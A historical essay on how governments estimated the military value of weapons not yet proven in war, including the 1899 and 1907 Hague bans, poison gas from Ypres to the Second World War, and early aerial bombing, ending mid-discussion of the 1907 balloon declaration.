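# Judging a weapon's military value before it matures, and how often states misjudged it

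## What is being judged when a state values an immature weapon?

States have tried since the nineteenth century to ban certain weapons before armies had used them much in war. A government negotiating such a ban has to estimate the weapon's military value with little evidence. In 1899, for example, twenty-six states discussed armaments and the laws of war at the First Hague Peace Conference. Delegates voted on a ban on projectiles "the only object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (Final Act, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC). No major power had gas shells in wide service at the time. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American delegate and naval strategist, spoke against the ban. In a speech reprinted in part by the U.S. Naval Institute (1927), he argued that nobody could prove that such shells were needlessly cruel or that they could not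 produce decisive results. Most states accepted the ban anyway. It failed in the First World War, when gas became a daily occurrence after the first chlorine attack in April 1915, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons.

Neither Mahan nor his opponents could cite a battle as evidence. Gas shells were an immature weapon, meaning one that does not yet exist or that armies have not yet used enough in war to show its effect. An early ban, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, is a prohibition that states agree to at this stage. The delegates had to guess the weapon's military value, which is what it adds to a state's chance of winning or deterring a war, compared with the state's best alternative and after the enemy has adapted. A government undervalues a weapon if later experience shows it to be more valuable than the government thought, and overvalues it if experience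 shows it to be less valuable.

A weapon's military value depends on the available alternatives. Gas and fire can both reach soldiers inside fortifications, but in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) judges gas far inferior to portable incendiary weapons for this purpose, because it lingers, costs more, acts slowly and can blow back on the army that releases it. An army with good flamethrowers might therefore gain little even from a gas that works perfectly. A weapon's value depends just as much on how the enemy adapts. Watts counts weapons that reach previously unreachable enemies among the most influential in history, but only until the other side fields adequate defences.

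### Five judgments in one estimate

An estimate of military value combines five judgments: whether the weapon will work, how large its effect will be, how much countermeasures will reduce that effect, which side will gain more, and what uses the weapon may have that nobody has thought of yet. A countermeasure is anything the defender does to reduce a weapon's effect, such as issuing gas masks against gas. People often argue about the weapon as a whole when they disagree about only one of the five judgments.

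Whether a weapon works and whether it gives a state an advantage over its rivals are separate questions, as the story of Robert Fulton's submarine shows. Fulton, an American inventor, signed a contract with the British government in 1804 to attack fleets with underwater bombs. On 15 October 1805 he blew up the brig *Dorothea* in front of the prime minister, William Pitt, and other officials, according to the introduction that a U.S. Navy captain wrote for Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928). The device worked, at least that day. Six days later Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and the British soon dropped Fulton. Earl St Vincent had already called Pitt a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want". His objection concerned relative advantage, which is how much more one state gains from a weapon than its rival does. Britain already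 had the strongest navy in the world, so a submarine that worked would leave it worse off than one that failed.

Uses that nobody has thought of are even harder to include in an estimate. The Russian army introduced an explosive bullet in 1863 for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 a newer version would explode even against a soft target, and the Russian government, reportedly afraid that armies would fire it at troops, called a conference. This led to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned the bullet before anyone had used it in war. The First World War showed that explosive bullets were useful in aerial fighting, a use that no expert could have included in an estimate in 1868. In 1923, as Royse recounts, the jurists who drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague made the bullets legitimate again.

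A state can correctly predict that a weapon will work and still misjudge its military value, as an invented example shows. State A develops a gas shell. Its engineers predict that 95 in 100 will burst and spread the gas properly, and on the firing range exactly 95 in 100 do. Ordinary explosive shells put 100 enemy soldiers out of action for every 1,000 fired, and A's general staff expects the same number of gas shells to put 400 out of action. Both sides fire 10,000 shells a month.

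| Situation | Soldiers A puts out of action per month | Soldiers A loses per month | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides use ordinary shells | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A's forecast for the gas shell | 4,000 | 1,000 | +3,000 |
| First real use, in wind and over rough ground | 2,000 | 1,000 | +1,000 |
| Rival has good masks and has copied the shell | 1,000 | 1,500 | −500 |
| A uses a little gas to hamper the rival's gunners | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

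In the third row the effect is half what the staff expected. In the fourth, the rival's masks have cut casualties from A's gas shell to 60 per 1,000, fewer than ordinary explosive causes, so A goes back to explosive. The rival has no reason to go back, because A's masks are poor and the copied shell still disables 150 per 1,000, so A has spent money and is now behind. Then one of A's officers notices that a few gas shells an hour, too few to matter in the totals, force the enemy's gun crews to work in masks and slow their fire by a third. That brings A's losses back to 1,000, until the rival does the same.

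Casualties are used here as a stand-in for the chance of winning a war, which nobody can measure on a test range. The last row does have a factual basis. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that chemical weapons are useful just by making the enemy fight in protective gear, which restricts soldiers' breathing and vision and worsens their aim. A casualty count would not include this effect.

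### What negotiators have to go on

Governments have mostly relied on trials, experience from the last war, analogy, expert committees and intelligence about rivals. Each provides evidence for some of the five judgments but almost none for others.

Trials are good evidence that a device works, but weaker evidence of how much it will achieve. They provide little evidence about countermeasures, because no enemy takes part. Pitt could not learn from the sinking of the *Dorothea* how a hostile fleet would behave once it knew about underwater bombs.

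The last war is better evidence in this respect, because real opponents were trying to survive it. By 1899 the torpedo had a substantial combat record. Royse credits Confederate torpedo boats in the American Civil War with 27 Union vessels, seven of them ironclads, and Japanese torpedo boats had sunk several Chinese warships in 1895. But most of this record came from surface boats and earlier kinds of torpedo, so anyone who used it to value the submarine was reasoning by analogy.

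Mahan also reasoned by analogy. He told the conference that people had denounced firearms, then shells, then torpedoes as barbarous, and that armies and navies had adopted all of them. This is a fair point about moral objections, but it is weak evidence that gas would be effective, because the list contains only weapons that succeeded. People tend to forget the denounced weapons that turned out to be useless, and a list of those would suggest the opposite.

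Expert committees bring habits and interests as well as knowledge. Watts notes that the diplomatic conferences of the period deferred heavily to military officers. He cites the weapons historian O'Connell, who observed that soldiers readily accept weapons with a familiar ancestor (the missile descends from the catapult shot) and tend to suppress those without one, such as submarines and gas when they were new. If O'Connell is right, a committee of officers may undervalue the weapons on which governments most need its advice. Experts' loyalty to their own states is another problem. At The Hague in 1899 the British delegate, Admiral Fisher, opposed limits on naval guns, partly by arguing that small nations benefited from complete freedom to develop new ones, but most of the small nations voted for the limits.

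A government learns from intelligence reports what its rival is building, and sometimes what the rival hopes for. In June 1803, while Fulton was still in Paris, the Admiralty sent its admirals a secret circular about him. Its informants claimed that he had stayed under water for seven hours, that his vessel moved at two and a half miles an hour, and that he could easily destroy the ships in the port of London. Fulton had heard that Napoleon considered him a charlatan. The French government, with the inventor at hand, apparently thought little of the weapon, while the British government was alarmed by reports of it. Probably neither had good grounds for its view. The circular's figures for speed and endurance may well have been accurate, but the claim that he could easily destroy London's shipping was a guess.

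### Military value and the chances of a treaty

A state that signs a treaty banning a weapon gives up that weapon in return for its rivals doing the same. Whether this is a good bargain depends on what the weapon is worth to each of them, so their estimates of its worth shape who proposes a ban, who blocks it and who later regrets signing.

In 1899, Russia proposed a ban on submarine torpedo boats. The Dutch delegate called the submarine a weapon for the weak, and Austria-Hungary wanted it for defending ports. France, whose fleet was much weaker than Britain's or Germany's, also valued it for defence. Britain, Germany and Italy would have accepted a ban if everyone else did. In Royse's account, the German delegate was willing because he doubted that such boats could undermine entire fleets, but Germany later relied heavily on submarines against Britain.

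Royse, a Columbia University fellow who had worked in official archives across Europe, drew a general rule from cases like this one. A weapon, he wrote, "will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". The two Hague conferences (the second met in 1907) left high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes legitimate. They condemned expanding bullets, explosive bullets and the dropping of projectiles from free balloons, and Royse considered such balloons practically worthless for bombing. The United States' position on privateering (licensing private ships to attack enemy trade) also followed its relative advantage. It refused to give up the practice in 1856, when its navy was small, and came to accept the ban as its navy grew.

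I̶t is a good rule of thumb, but it has two weaknesses.

Royse had independent evidence, the record of sinkings, that torpedoes were valuable. For some other proposals, such as limits on the size of armies, he relied largely on the great powers' refusal to accept them. Inferring value from refusal and then explaining the refusal by that value is close to circular. The rule also doesn't specify when to measure effectiveness. The explosive bullet fits the rule only if its value is judged at the time of each decision, since it was low in 1868 and high in 1923. Royse himself was cautious and denied that the conferences had demonstrated any constant principle.

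Later writers kept military utility central but added other factors. Watts's six criteria are effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility (whether field hospitals can treat the wounds), disruptiveness and notoriety. He suggests that effectiveness may be the most important, and divides it into access to the enemy's vulnerable points and the capacity to dominate or win. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, lists eight factors that influence whether a ban succeeds. The two that concern military worth are whether the weapon has demonstrated military or strategic utility and whether it is the only means of achieving certain goals. The other six are unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects, the clarity of the ban, earlier regulation, public pressure, and how many and which states join.

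Scharre and Lamberth reduce all this to desirability and feasibility. A ban is desirable to a state when the weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its perceived military value. It is feasible when the terms are clear, states are able to comply and to check on each other, and few states need to agree. They call military value the most important influence on desirability, but reject the idea that states ban only useless weapons. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, and the states that have them keep them because they are uniquely effective. Chemical weapons have real uses, and most states have nevertheless given them up, partly from fear that an enemy would reply in kind. This seems to me

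an that Royse's rule describes a strong tendency, which enough revulsion and fear of retaliation can override.

In all these accounts, a state's decision depends on the value it believes the weapon has. Scharre and Lamberth say so explicitly with the word "perceived", Royse wrote of weapons "deemed vital by some states", and Watts explains the resistance to nuclear limits by "perceived war-winning effectiveness". This belief is probably fairly accurate for a weapon with a long record in battle, but it can be very wrong when a state signs a treaty on an immature one. Crootof's test of demonstrated utility can't be applied at that point because the weapon hasn't yet been shown to be useful or useless.

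The gap also makes the historical record hard to interpret. Watts observes that states have been somewhat more willing to regulate weapons they have not yet deployed, such as gas in 1899, biological weapons in 1925 and blinding lasers in the 1990s, though he calls the connection tenuous. Those weapons may have been easy to ban because they were of little use, or because governments mistakenly thought so when nobody had tried them. A government that undervalues a weapon may readily sign a ban that it later finds hard to keep, while one that overvalues it may refuse a ban when it would have given up almost nothing by accepting. Scharre and Lamberth find such mistakes in the 1899 declarations, where, for instance, the delegates who restricted bombing from balloons did not fully foresee how futile defence against air attack would prove. Testing Royse's rule on an early ban therefore requires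 two estimates of the weapon's value, the one governments held when they signed and the one later experience supports.

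## How did governments judge poison gas between 1899 and 1945?

Poison gas is a good case for comparing the two estimates because governments judged it repeatedly over 46 years, first at The Hague in 1899, then during the First World War and again between the wars. In the Second World War, the main European belligerents built up large stocks and left them in store.

### 1899: a ban on a weapon nobody had

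The gas ban replaced a failed Russian proposal at the First Hague Peace Conference to prohibit new and more powerful explosives. After the British and French admirals objected, Captain Scheine, the Russian naval delegate, proposed banning projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases instead, as Hull (1908) recounts in *The Two Hague Conferences*. An Austro-Hungarian delegate pointed out that all explosives give off more or less harmful gas, so Scheine limited the ban to projectiles made to spread such gases. The ICRC's text of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* makes spreading gas their "sole" object. Hull's version lacks that word, which matters for a shell that carries both gas and a deadly charge of explosive.

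The declaration had other gaps. It covered only projectiles, so it did not mention gas that an army released from containers for the wind to carry. It applied only in wars among the parties, and it stopped applying once a state outside the agreement joined such a war.

Supporters of the ban argued that gas was cruel. They compared it to poisoning drinking water, feared that it would kill more civilians in a besieged city than ordinary shells would, and thought asphyxiation was a worse death than being shot. Hull lists no argument for the ban that concerns the military value of gas.

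Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, reprints the reasons his fellow American delegate Mahan gave for voting against a ban on gas shells. Besides comparing the shells with firearms and torpedoes, Mahan objected that nobody had tested one adequately, so the delegates would be voting without knowing what it could do. He also thought it illogical to object to gas when everyone accepted sinking an ironclad at midnight and leaving four or five hundred men to drown. Once somebody had produced a working shell, he wrote, "then, and not before, will men be able to vote intelligently on the subject".

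Mahan cast the only vote against the ban in the naval subcommission. Its Dutch chairman, van Karnebeek, later asked the Americans to make the vote unanimous, because six of the states in favour had made that a condition. Mahan refused. Britain then voted no as well, and the other 24 states signed. At least five of the six must have signed without unanimity, so they can't have thought they were giving up much.

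Ambassador Andrew White, the head of the American delegation, privately disagreed with Mahan. He wrote in his diary that torpedoes hit only military forces, whereas gas bombs might kill women and children in towns. But he asked what a layman could do against "the foremost contemporary military and naval experts", although those experts had no more experience of gas shells than he did.

Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, argues in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that the ban passed because delegates wanted some agreement to show for the conference and found it relatively easy to ban something no one yet had. He called the ban "almost a throwaway" in a radio interview, BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*.

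The behaviour of the conditional voters supports him, and so does Davis's *Working Memoranda: the Rules of War on Land* (1907), which gave the American delegates to the Second Hague Conference confidential advice on each rule. Davis thought the first conference had been wrong to legislate about weapons that did not exist. He favoured repealing the gas declaration but did not consider repeal important enough for the delegation to bring up. He also believed that inventors were now improving existing kinds of weapon rather than discovering new ones. In 1915 the German army attacked with chlorine, which chemists had known since 1774.

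Price's explanation is incomplete, though, because the 1899 conference refused to ban another weapon that no army had adopted. In the vote on automatic muskets, which Davis reprints, nine states favoured a ban, six opposed it and six abstained. Russia was the only great power in favour. The difference is probably that any officer could imagine what an automatic musket would do, since it was a rifle that fired faster, whereas gas did not resemble a familiar weapon. A ban on gas was easy to accept because nobody had it and also because hardly anybody could picture its use.

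Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, which left only the United States outside it. John Hay, the American secretary of state, had warned in his instructions of 1899 that such an agreement might not hold under the temptations of war, and the declaration did not hold.

### Ypres, April 1915

The German army's first large trial of gas went badly. On 31 January 1915 it fired 18,000 shells filled with xylyl bromide, an early tear gas, at Russian lines near Bolimow, west of Warsaw. General Max Hoffmann, who watched from a church tower, "had expected much greater results" (quoted in History News Network's *How deadly was the poison gas of WW1?*). Nobody had known that severe cold would destroy most of the effect. According to Military History Online's *The Second Battle of Ypres*, the failure left Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German General Staff, doubtful about the next attempt.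 Bolimow was poor evidence about that attempt, which would use a different gas, released from cylinders instead of shells, in spring weather.

According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Falkenhayn ordered the attack at Ypres in Belgium as an experiment, and the planners focused on testing the gas rather than breaking through the front. The history *The Second Battle of Ypres, 1915* adds that the German command considered a major breakthrough inconceivable and thought reserves unnecessary.

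On the evening of 22 April, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine. *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (Weekly, 1988) describes a greenish cloud about six feet high that drifted into the French trenches and settled in every hollow. Chlorine strips the lining of the lungs, which then fill with fluid. Two French divisions, one of them Algerian, collapsed and left a gap about four miles wide.

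Estimates of the dead differ greatly. Weekly, a U.S. Army colonel, gives 5,000 dead and 10,000 wounded, while *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) gives at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured. The lower figures are easier to believe, because Weekly adds 5,000 more dead from a second attack less than two days later, and his total of 10,000 exceeds the official number of British gas deaths for the whole war.

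The German infantry followed the gas cloud cautiously, wearing primitive respirators and watching for traps. They took 51 guns and 2,000 prisoners before nightfall, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Then they dug in because they had reached Pilckem Ridge, their assigned objective. The Duke of Württemberg, who commanded the sector, had no reserves to send after them. Canadian and British troops closed the gap.

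Falkenhayn expected too little from the first use of gas, at Ypres, so he kept no troops ready to go through a hole in the enemy's line. This was one reason the attack achieved so little. Anyone who later judged gas by the ground taken there was therefore partly judging the German plan.

It is harder to say how much Germany lost by this. A 1927 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute called the timing one of the German staff's most serious errors. It claimed that gas might twice have decided the war if Germany had saved it for a very large attack followed by a general offensive. Such an attack could plausibly have won the battle, but it is doubtful that it would have decided the war. At Ypres the cylinders had been ready since March, and the Germans had to wait for the wind to change. A general offensive would have needed the right wind along a much longer front, and the secret could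 have leaked on any day that the army's reserves stood waiting for it.

The attack defeated the purpose of the Hague ban, but Weekly's description of it as a clear violation is doubtful, because the declaration covered projectiles and the Germans had released the gas from cylinders. The drafters of 1899 had roughly foreseen the weapon, but they had expected it to be delivered by shell.

### Masks, training and mustard gas

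The first countermeasure was a wet cloth, since chlorine dissolves in water. Canadian troops who breathed through soaked cloths fought off the second gas attack on 24 April, according to History of War's *Second battle of Ypres, 22 April-25 May 1915*. After an appeal by Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, women in England made 100,000 protective pads within a day.

In December 1915 the Germans introduced phosgene, a deadlier gas than chlorine that attacks the lower lungs. They believed that no mask could stop it and that it would win the war, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. But British intelligence had learned of it in advance, and the army had suitable protection by the time of the attack. After underestimating chlorine, the Germans overestimated phosgene because they did not consider how the enemy would respond.

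Equipment helped only men who used it properly. The same article attributes many early losses to soldiers not following instructions, and reports that casualties fell as "gas discipline" improved.

Mustard gas reversed this progress. It is an oily liquid that blisters the skin through clothing and stays in the soil, so a mask was no longer enough protection. The Germans first fired it at Ypres in July 1917, against British troops who did not recognise the faint smell and felt nothing for hours. By Weekly's figures, the British army suffered about 20,000 gas casualties in the 27 months before mustard gas and more than 160,000 in the 16 months after, or roughly 740 a month before and 10,000 a month after. Heavier use of gas also contributed to the rise. Armies on all sides used about 3,900 tons in 1915 and about 65,000 tons in 1918.

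Gas disabled far more men than it killed. The Trench, citing Harris and Paxman's *A Higher Form of Killing* (1982), gives the official British figures as 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom no more than 6,062 (3.3 per cent) died. Weekly's two figures add up to about the same total, but this is weak confirmation because they may well come from the same official count. Documents declassified later showed that that count had left out whole categories of victims. The total for all armies is even less certain. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) puts the number of victims at about half a million, and Weekly puts it at nearly 1.3 million.

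American figures show the same pattern. Gas caused about 30 per cent of American casualties, and two per cent of these men died, compared with 24 per cent of the other casualties. After the war, supporters of gas cited such numbers to argue that it was humane. The numbers are a poor measure of its military value, because gas also took men out of the fighting by blinding them and putting them in hospital.

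Historians and analysts still disagree about how much military value gas had by 1918. *World War I and Legacy Chemical Weapons* (2015), from the commercial intelligence firm Stratfor, calls it largely ineffective, easy to counter and hard to use. Spiers, in *Gas Warfare in the First World War* (2017), accepts that gas did not win the war but rejects the view that it failed. He treats it as a way to harass the enemy and make other weapons more effective.

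Spiers has the better case on whether gas was useful. The armies had four years to find out whether it was worth using, and they used more of it each year. But a useful weapon doesn't necessarily give an army an advantage over its enemy. Each side needed gas and masks largely because the other had them, and the prevailing wind on the Western Front blew towards the German lines. Gas was useful to every army by the end of the war, but it did not decide the outcome.

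### Forecasts between the wars

After 1918 governments had real evidence, and the forecasts became more extreme.

Supporters of gas in the armies and laboratories admitted that it had decided no battle, but argued that the war had not been a fair test. They said that delivery had been crude and dependent on the wind, that artillery had been inaccurate, and that lewisite, a new arsenic-based blistering agent, had come too late for the front. The Trench traces this reasoning back to Mahan. The argument was sensible before anyone had tried gas, but after four years of use it had become a way to explain away any disappointing result. The same people pointed to successes in colonial campaigns, usually without mentioning that the victims had hardly any protection and could not retaliate with gas.

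Opponents of gas made even larger claims for it. The General Board of the U.S. Navy warned that gas warfare threatened to become "so efficient as to endanger the very existence of civilization". In 1927 the British MP Ellen Wilkinson predicted that chemical bombs would make cities "utterly uninhabitable". H. G. Wells and Bertrand Russell were still warning the British public about poison gas just before the Second World War. These forecasts depended on bombers delivering the gas, and what bombers could do was also uncertain.

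The war offered little evidence on this point, because gas had reached few civilians. Price thinks this lack of experience kept people afraid of gas, since they got used to high-explosive bombs by living through them but could only imagine gas attacks on cities.

At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee on chemical warfare concluded that no treaty could stop research on new gases or restrict the manufacture of gases that industry needed. It reported that the only practical limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians. Citing public opinion, the American delegation set aside the advice of its own experts, and Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, proposed a complete ban on use. The conference adopted the ban, but the treaty containing it never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines and would not ratify it.

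The Geneva Protocol of 1925 came out of a conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on trading in chemical weapons, but the delegates couldn't separate the chemicals used in war from those used in ordinary industry. They lacked the time and means to solve this problem, so they banned the use of the weapons instead. The Protocol prohibits "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war, however an army delivers them, as well as bacteriological methods.

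The Geneva Protocol does not ban production or stockpiles, and it has no provisions for inspection or punishment. About 30 states reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first, so Weekly describes the Protocol as at best a promise of no first use. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, partly because of worries about its own readiness for chemical war.

In 1899 governments renounced a weapon they could hardly imagine. By 1925 they knew what gas could do, and many feared it could do much more, so they promised not to use it first and kept the means to retaliate. This was reasonable for a state that overvalued gas, because it limited the danger of misjudging its rivals. Sir Robert Borden, the Canadian delegate at Washington, had expected in 1922 that a ban on use would not stop anyone from preparing.

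Two parties to the earlier Hague agreements soon used gas on enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft over Ethiopian soldiers and civilians from late 1935, although it had joined the Protocol. The Ethiopians were mostly barefoot and had no protective clothing, so the results are weak evidence of how gas would work against a European army. Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used gas against China from 1937, and by 1939 the Chinese government had counted 886 instances.

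### Why the European powers did not use gas after 1939

Nearly everyone expected the Second World War to be a gas war. Britain had issued 38 million masks to civilians by 1939, and Germany issued more than 28 million. Neither country had much gas at first. Britain had enough for effective retaliation by December 1941, according to Weekly, and by 1945 the belligerents together had more than half a million tons of chemical weapons ready. They moved some of these weapons close to the front. When a German bomber hit an Allied supply ship at Bari in Italy, the ship's cargo of mustard gas bombs killed 83 people and injured 617.

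Germany also developed nerve agents, a new kind of chemical weapon. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist working on insecticides, recognised the military potential of tabun. It is colourless and almost odourless, acts through the skin as well as by inhalation, and killed laboratory animals within 10 to 15 minutes. Sarin, ten times as toxic, followed in 1938. By early 1942 a large factory in Silesia was producing nerve agents. The Allies had nothing comparable and did not know about them until they captured German stocks in April 1945.

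German leaders don't seem to have understood how far ahead they were. Price said in the BackStory interview that President Roosevelt's disapproval of gas made it hard for American officers to get money for it, so they thought they were probably less well equipped than their opponents. He said the Germans "thought the exact same thing". He cited no documents for this, and his remark doesn't show exactly which weapons the Germans believed the Allies had. If he is right, Germany had a weapon its enemies didn't know about but still thought they had the advantage, so its secret lead would have had little effect on its decisions.

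Even with an accurate estimate, Germany might not have attacked. Allied bombers could reach German cities, and nerve agents could not protect those cities from Allied mustard gas.

Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that scholars largely agree on three reasons for non-use: mutual warnings of retaliation, revulsion among governments reinforced by public opinion and the Protocol, and armies that were not ready for chemical war. Scholars disagree about how much each reason mattered.

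Masks and training had reduced the effect of gas by 1918, and both sides had more of both by 1940. Price and Tannenwald note that military establishments nevertheless often judged gas useful. Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the U.S. Army called it "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses" in the Pacific. Weekly thinks it might have changed the outcome at Dunkirk, and Price makes a similar claim for the Normandy landings. These claims deserve some caution, since they are forecasts of the kind that had failed for phosgene. Still, they show that commanders had not dismissed gas, and the money governments spent on it suggests the same. The view that gas was not worth using against prepared troops can therefore explain why no general felt he had to have it, but not why governments that considered it potentially decisive held back.

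Fear of retaliation explains more of the European case. Even Price, who has argued for the taboo more than most, writes that fear of retaliatory attacks "largely kept Hitler restrained". After a German shell hit an American gas dump at Anzio in Italy and gas drifted towards the German lines, the American commander quickly told his German counterpart that the release was unintentional. He evidently thought that one misunderstanding could start a gas war. Fear of retaliation would also explain why Italy and Japan used gas on countries that could not retaliate with gas, while Britain and Germany, which could, did not use it on each other.

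But fear of retaliation leaves two things unexplained. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, although Price and Tannenwald judge that Japan could not have threatened to retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation also did not stop either side from bombing cities with high explosive and incendiaries, and Price and Tannenwald ask why gas should have been feared more when those weapons could kill as many people.

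Their answer is the taboo, a shared belief that gas is an illegitimate weapon however useful it is. In their account, it worked mainly before the war, by keeping gas from becoming a normal part of armies' equipment and training. An officer who wanted to start a gas war in 1939 would have needed stocks, doctrine and money that his government had been reluctant to provide. The taboo also set gas clearly apart from other weapons, so firing even one gas shell would have been a far more serious step than dropping another incendiary bomb. Price traces this distinction to the 1899 ban. On his reading, the ban helped to restrain governments in the Second World War, even though delegates had agreed to it because it required little of them and it had failed completely in the First.

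The evidence that the taboo restrained people is weaker when they had strong reasons to break it. General George Marshall, the U.S. Army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) takes this as a sign that a taboo restrains individuals much less when it conflicts with another norm they care about. Moral feeling is also unlikely to have kept Hitler from using gas in battle, since he used it in the concentration camps.

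Fear of retaliation therefore best explains the decisions that Germany and Britain made during the war. The taboo helps to explain why both entered it with so little gas and why they treated gas differently from bombs, and it is a larger part of the explanation in the Pacific. The low military usefulness of gas had less influence, though it made restraint easier.

Forecasts that gas would destroy cities overestimated the gas used in the First World War. But no army used nerve agents against a well-equipped opponent between 1939 and 1945, so their value in such a war remained as much a guess as the gas shell's value had been for Mahan.

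## How did they judge bombing from the air, from balloons to bombers?

Armies had already tried bombing from balloons by 1899, with poor results, whereas gas shells hardly existed. In 1849 the Austrian army besieging Venice sent up paper balloons carrying explosives. *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by an American military lawyer, reports that they did little damage and that some drifted back and exploded over the Austrians. Later armies mostly used balloons to observe the enemy. During the siege of Paris in 1870–71, 64 balloons carried passengers, dispatches and pigeons out of the city. None got back in, because free balloons can't be steered.

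Within forty years, governments went from treating bombing as a minor matter to expecting it to kill hundreds of thousands of people in two months.

### The five-year ban of 1899

Russia put bombing from the air on the agenda in a circular of December 1898, which proposed to forbid dropping explosives from balloons "or by similar means". That wording covered steerable airships and aeroplanes, which no army yet had in service. *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907* (Scott, 1915) reprints the circular.

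Controlled flight was closer than most delegates thought. Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* lists the evidence available to them. Two Frenchmen had flown an electric airship in 1884. An aluminium airship had made headway against a high wind in Germany in 1897 before it was wrecked, and Count Zeppelin was building his first airship. After Samuel Langley's steam-driven model flew three-quarters of a mile, the United States government had given him $50,000 for an aeroplane that could carry a man. But the French war ministry had stopped funding another inventor's aeroplane after a failed trial in 1897, and many civilian delegates considered flying machines a fantasy.

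A subcommittee first voted for a permanent ban, with France, Britain and Romania against. Captain William Crozier, the American army delegate, objected that the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever". He proposed a ban that would expire after five years. The subcommittee did not vote on his amendment because it was out of order, so he proposed it again in the full committee. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia asked for at least ten years, then accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous. Crozier's colleague Mahan made the same objection to the ban on gas shells and voted against that ban.

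Crozier argued that nobody could aim a bomb from an existing balloon. The bomb would probably hit people who had nothing to do with the battle, and killing them would be "of no practical advantage" to the side that dropped it. A steerable airship, however, might hit an important point at a critical moment and decide a battle, and it would endanger civilians no more than artillery did. Crozier therefore expected steerable airships to make bombing both useful and acceptable, and he wanted the ban to end at about the time this happened.

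Commentators disagree about whether Crozier wanted a permanent ban. The Lieber Institute article contrasts Royse's account with that of A. Pearce Higgins, an early commentator on the Hague conferences, who described a "strenuous" attempt by Crozier to make the ban permanent. Higgins was almost certainly wrong. The published proceedings, as Royse cites them, show that Crozier opposed a permanent ban in the subcommittee and proposed the five-year limit in the full committee. Holls, a member of the same delegation, also credits the limit to Crozier's motion.

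Holls says the committee acted "for humanitarian reasons alone", but Royse finds the motives "entirely without humanitarian sentiment". We can't tell from the debates who is right, because either motive would have led a delegate to vote the same way. A bomb that nobody can aim is useless to a general and dangerous to bystanders. The two motives would favor different votes only once somebody built an airship that could be steered.

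Russia may also have been thinking of relative advantage. It had ordered an airship from a French firm in 1886 and rejected it. Another, built at St Petersburg in 1895, was wrecked while being filled with gas. Royse infers that Russia wanted to prohibit a weapon that other states were about to have and that it seemed unable to build. His evidence is circumstantial, since nobody at the conference mentioned a particular powered airship. Russia's change of position eight years later makes the inference more plausible.

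Crozier's sense of timing was good. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and two great powers had airships in their armed forces by 1907. Unlike the civilians, who undervalued aircraft, the soldiers who insisted on a time limit judged correctly that the free balloon was a poor weapon and that its successors might be good ones. They agreed to give up bombing only while it seemed worthless.

The conference approved the ban unanimously, but the ban did not bind every state there. The Dutch government keeps the ratifications, and its list, the Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, gives ratification dates for 23 of the 26 states at the conference. Britain is not on the list. The United States and the Ottoman Empire are listed as having signed but not ratified, although the American government's own treaty series records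 a ratification in 1900. Under the text in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years*, the ban, like the gas declaration, applied only in wars in which every belligerent was a party to it, so it would not have bound anyone in a war that Britain fought in.

Russia and Japan had both ratified the five-year ban when they went to war in February 1904. Neither bombed the other from the air, but this is weak evidence that the ban worked, because neither had a usable military airship. The ban expired on 4 September 1905, the day before they signed their peace treaty.

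### Britain and Russia change sides

At the Second Hague Conference in 1907, Belgium proposed renewing the expired ban. The United Press Association's cable from The Hague, *The Peace Convention*, reported that 30 states supported the proposal in committee, five opposed it and nine abstained. The table compares what five powers did at the two conferences with the state of their military air programmes in 1907, as the Lieber Institute article describes them.

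| State | Position in 1899 | Air programme by 1907 | Position in 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Proposed a permanent ban | Growing fast | Voted against renewal |
| France | Opposed a permanent ban, accepted five years | The leading air power | Voted against renewal |
| Germany | Raised the idea of five years | Large fleet of airships | Would agree only if everyone did |
| Britain | Opposed a permanent ban, did not sign | Negligible | Supported renewal |
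| United States | Proposed the five-year limit | Negligible | Accepted renewal |

The pattern fits relative advantage well. The three states with airships or a growing programme stayed out of the new declaration, and the two with almost nothing joined it. Germany's condition made sense because a ban that bound Germany but not its neighbour France would have been worse for Germany than no ban.

Britain probably reversed itself because it relied on command of the sea to keep enemies away from its coast, and an airship could fly over the fleet. If so, its position resembled the one Earl St Vincent took on Fulton's submarine. This explanation is an inference. According to a newspaper report headed *Hague Peace Convention*, the British delegate, Lord Reay, argued only that earth and sea gave armies enough room to fight and that it would be better to leave the air free.

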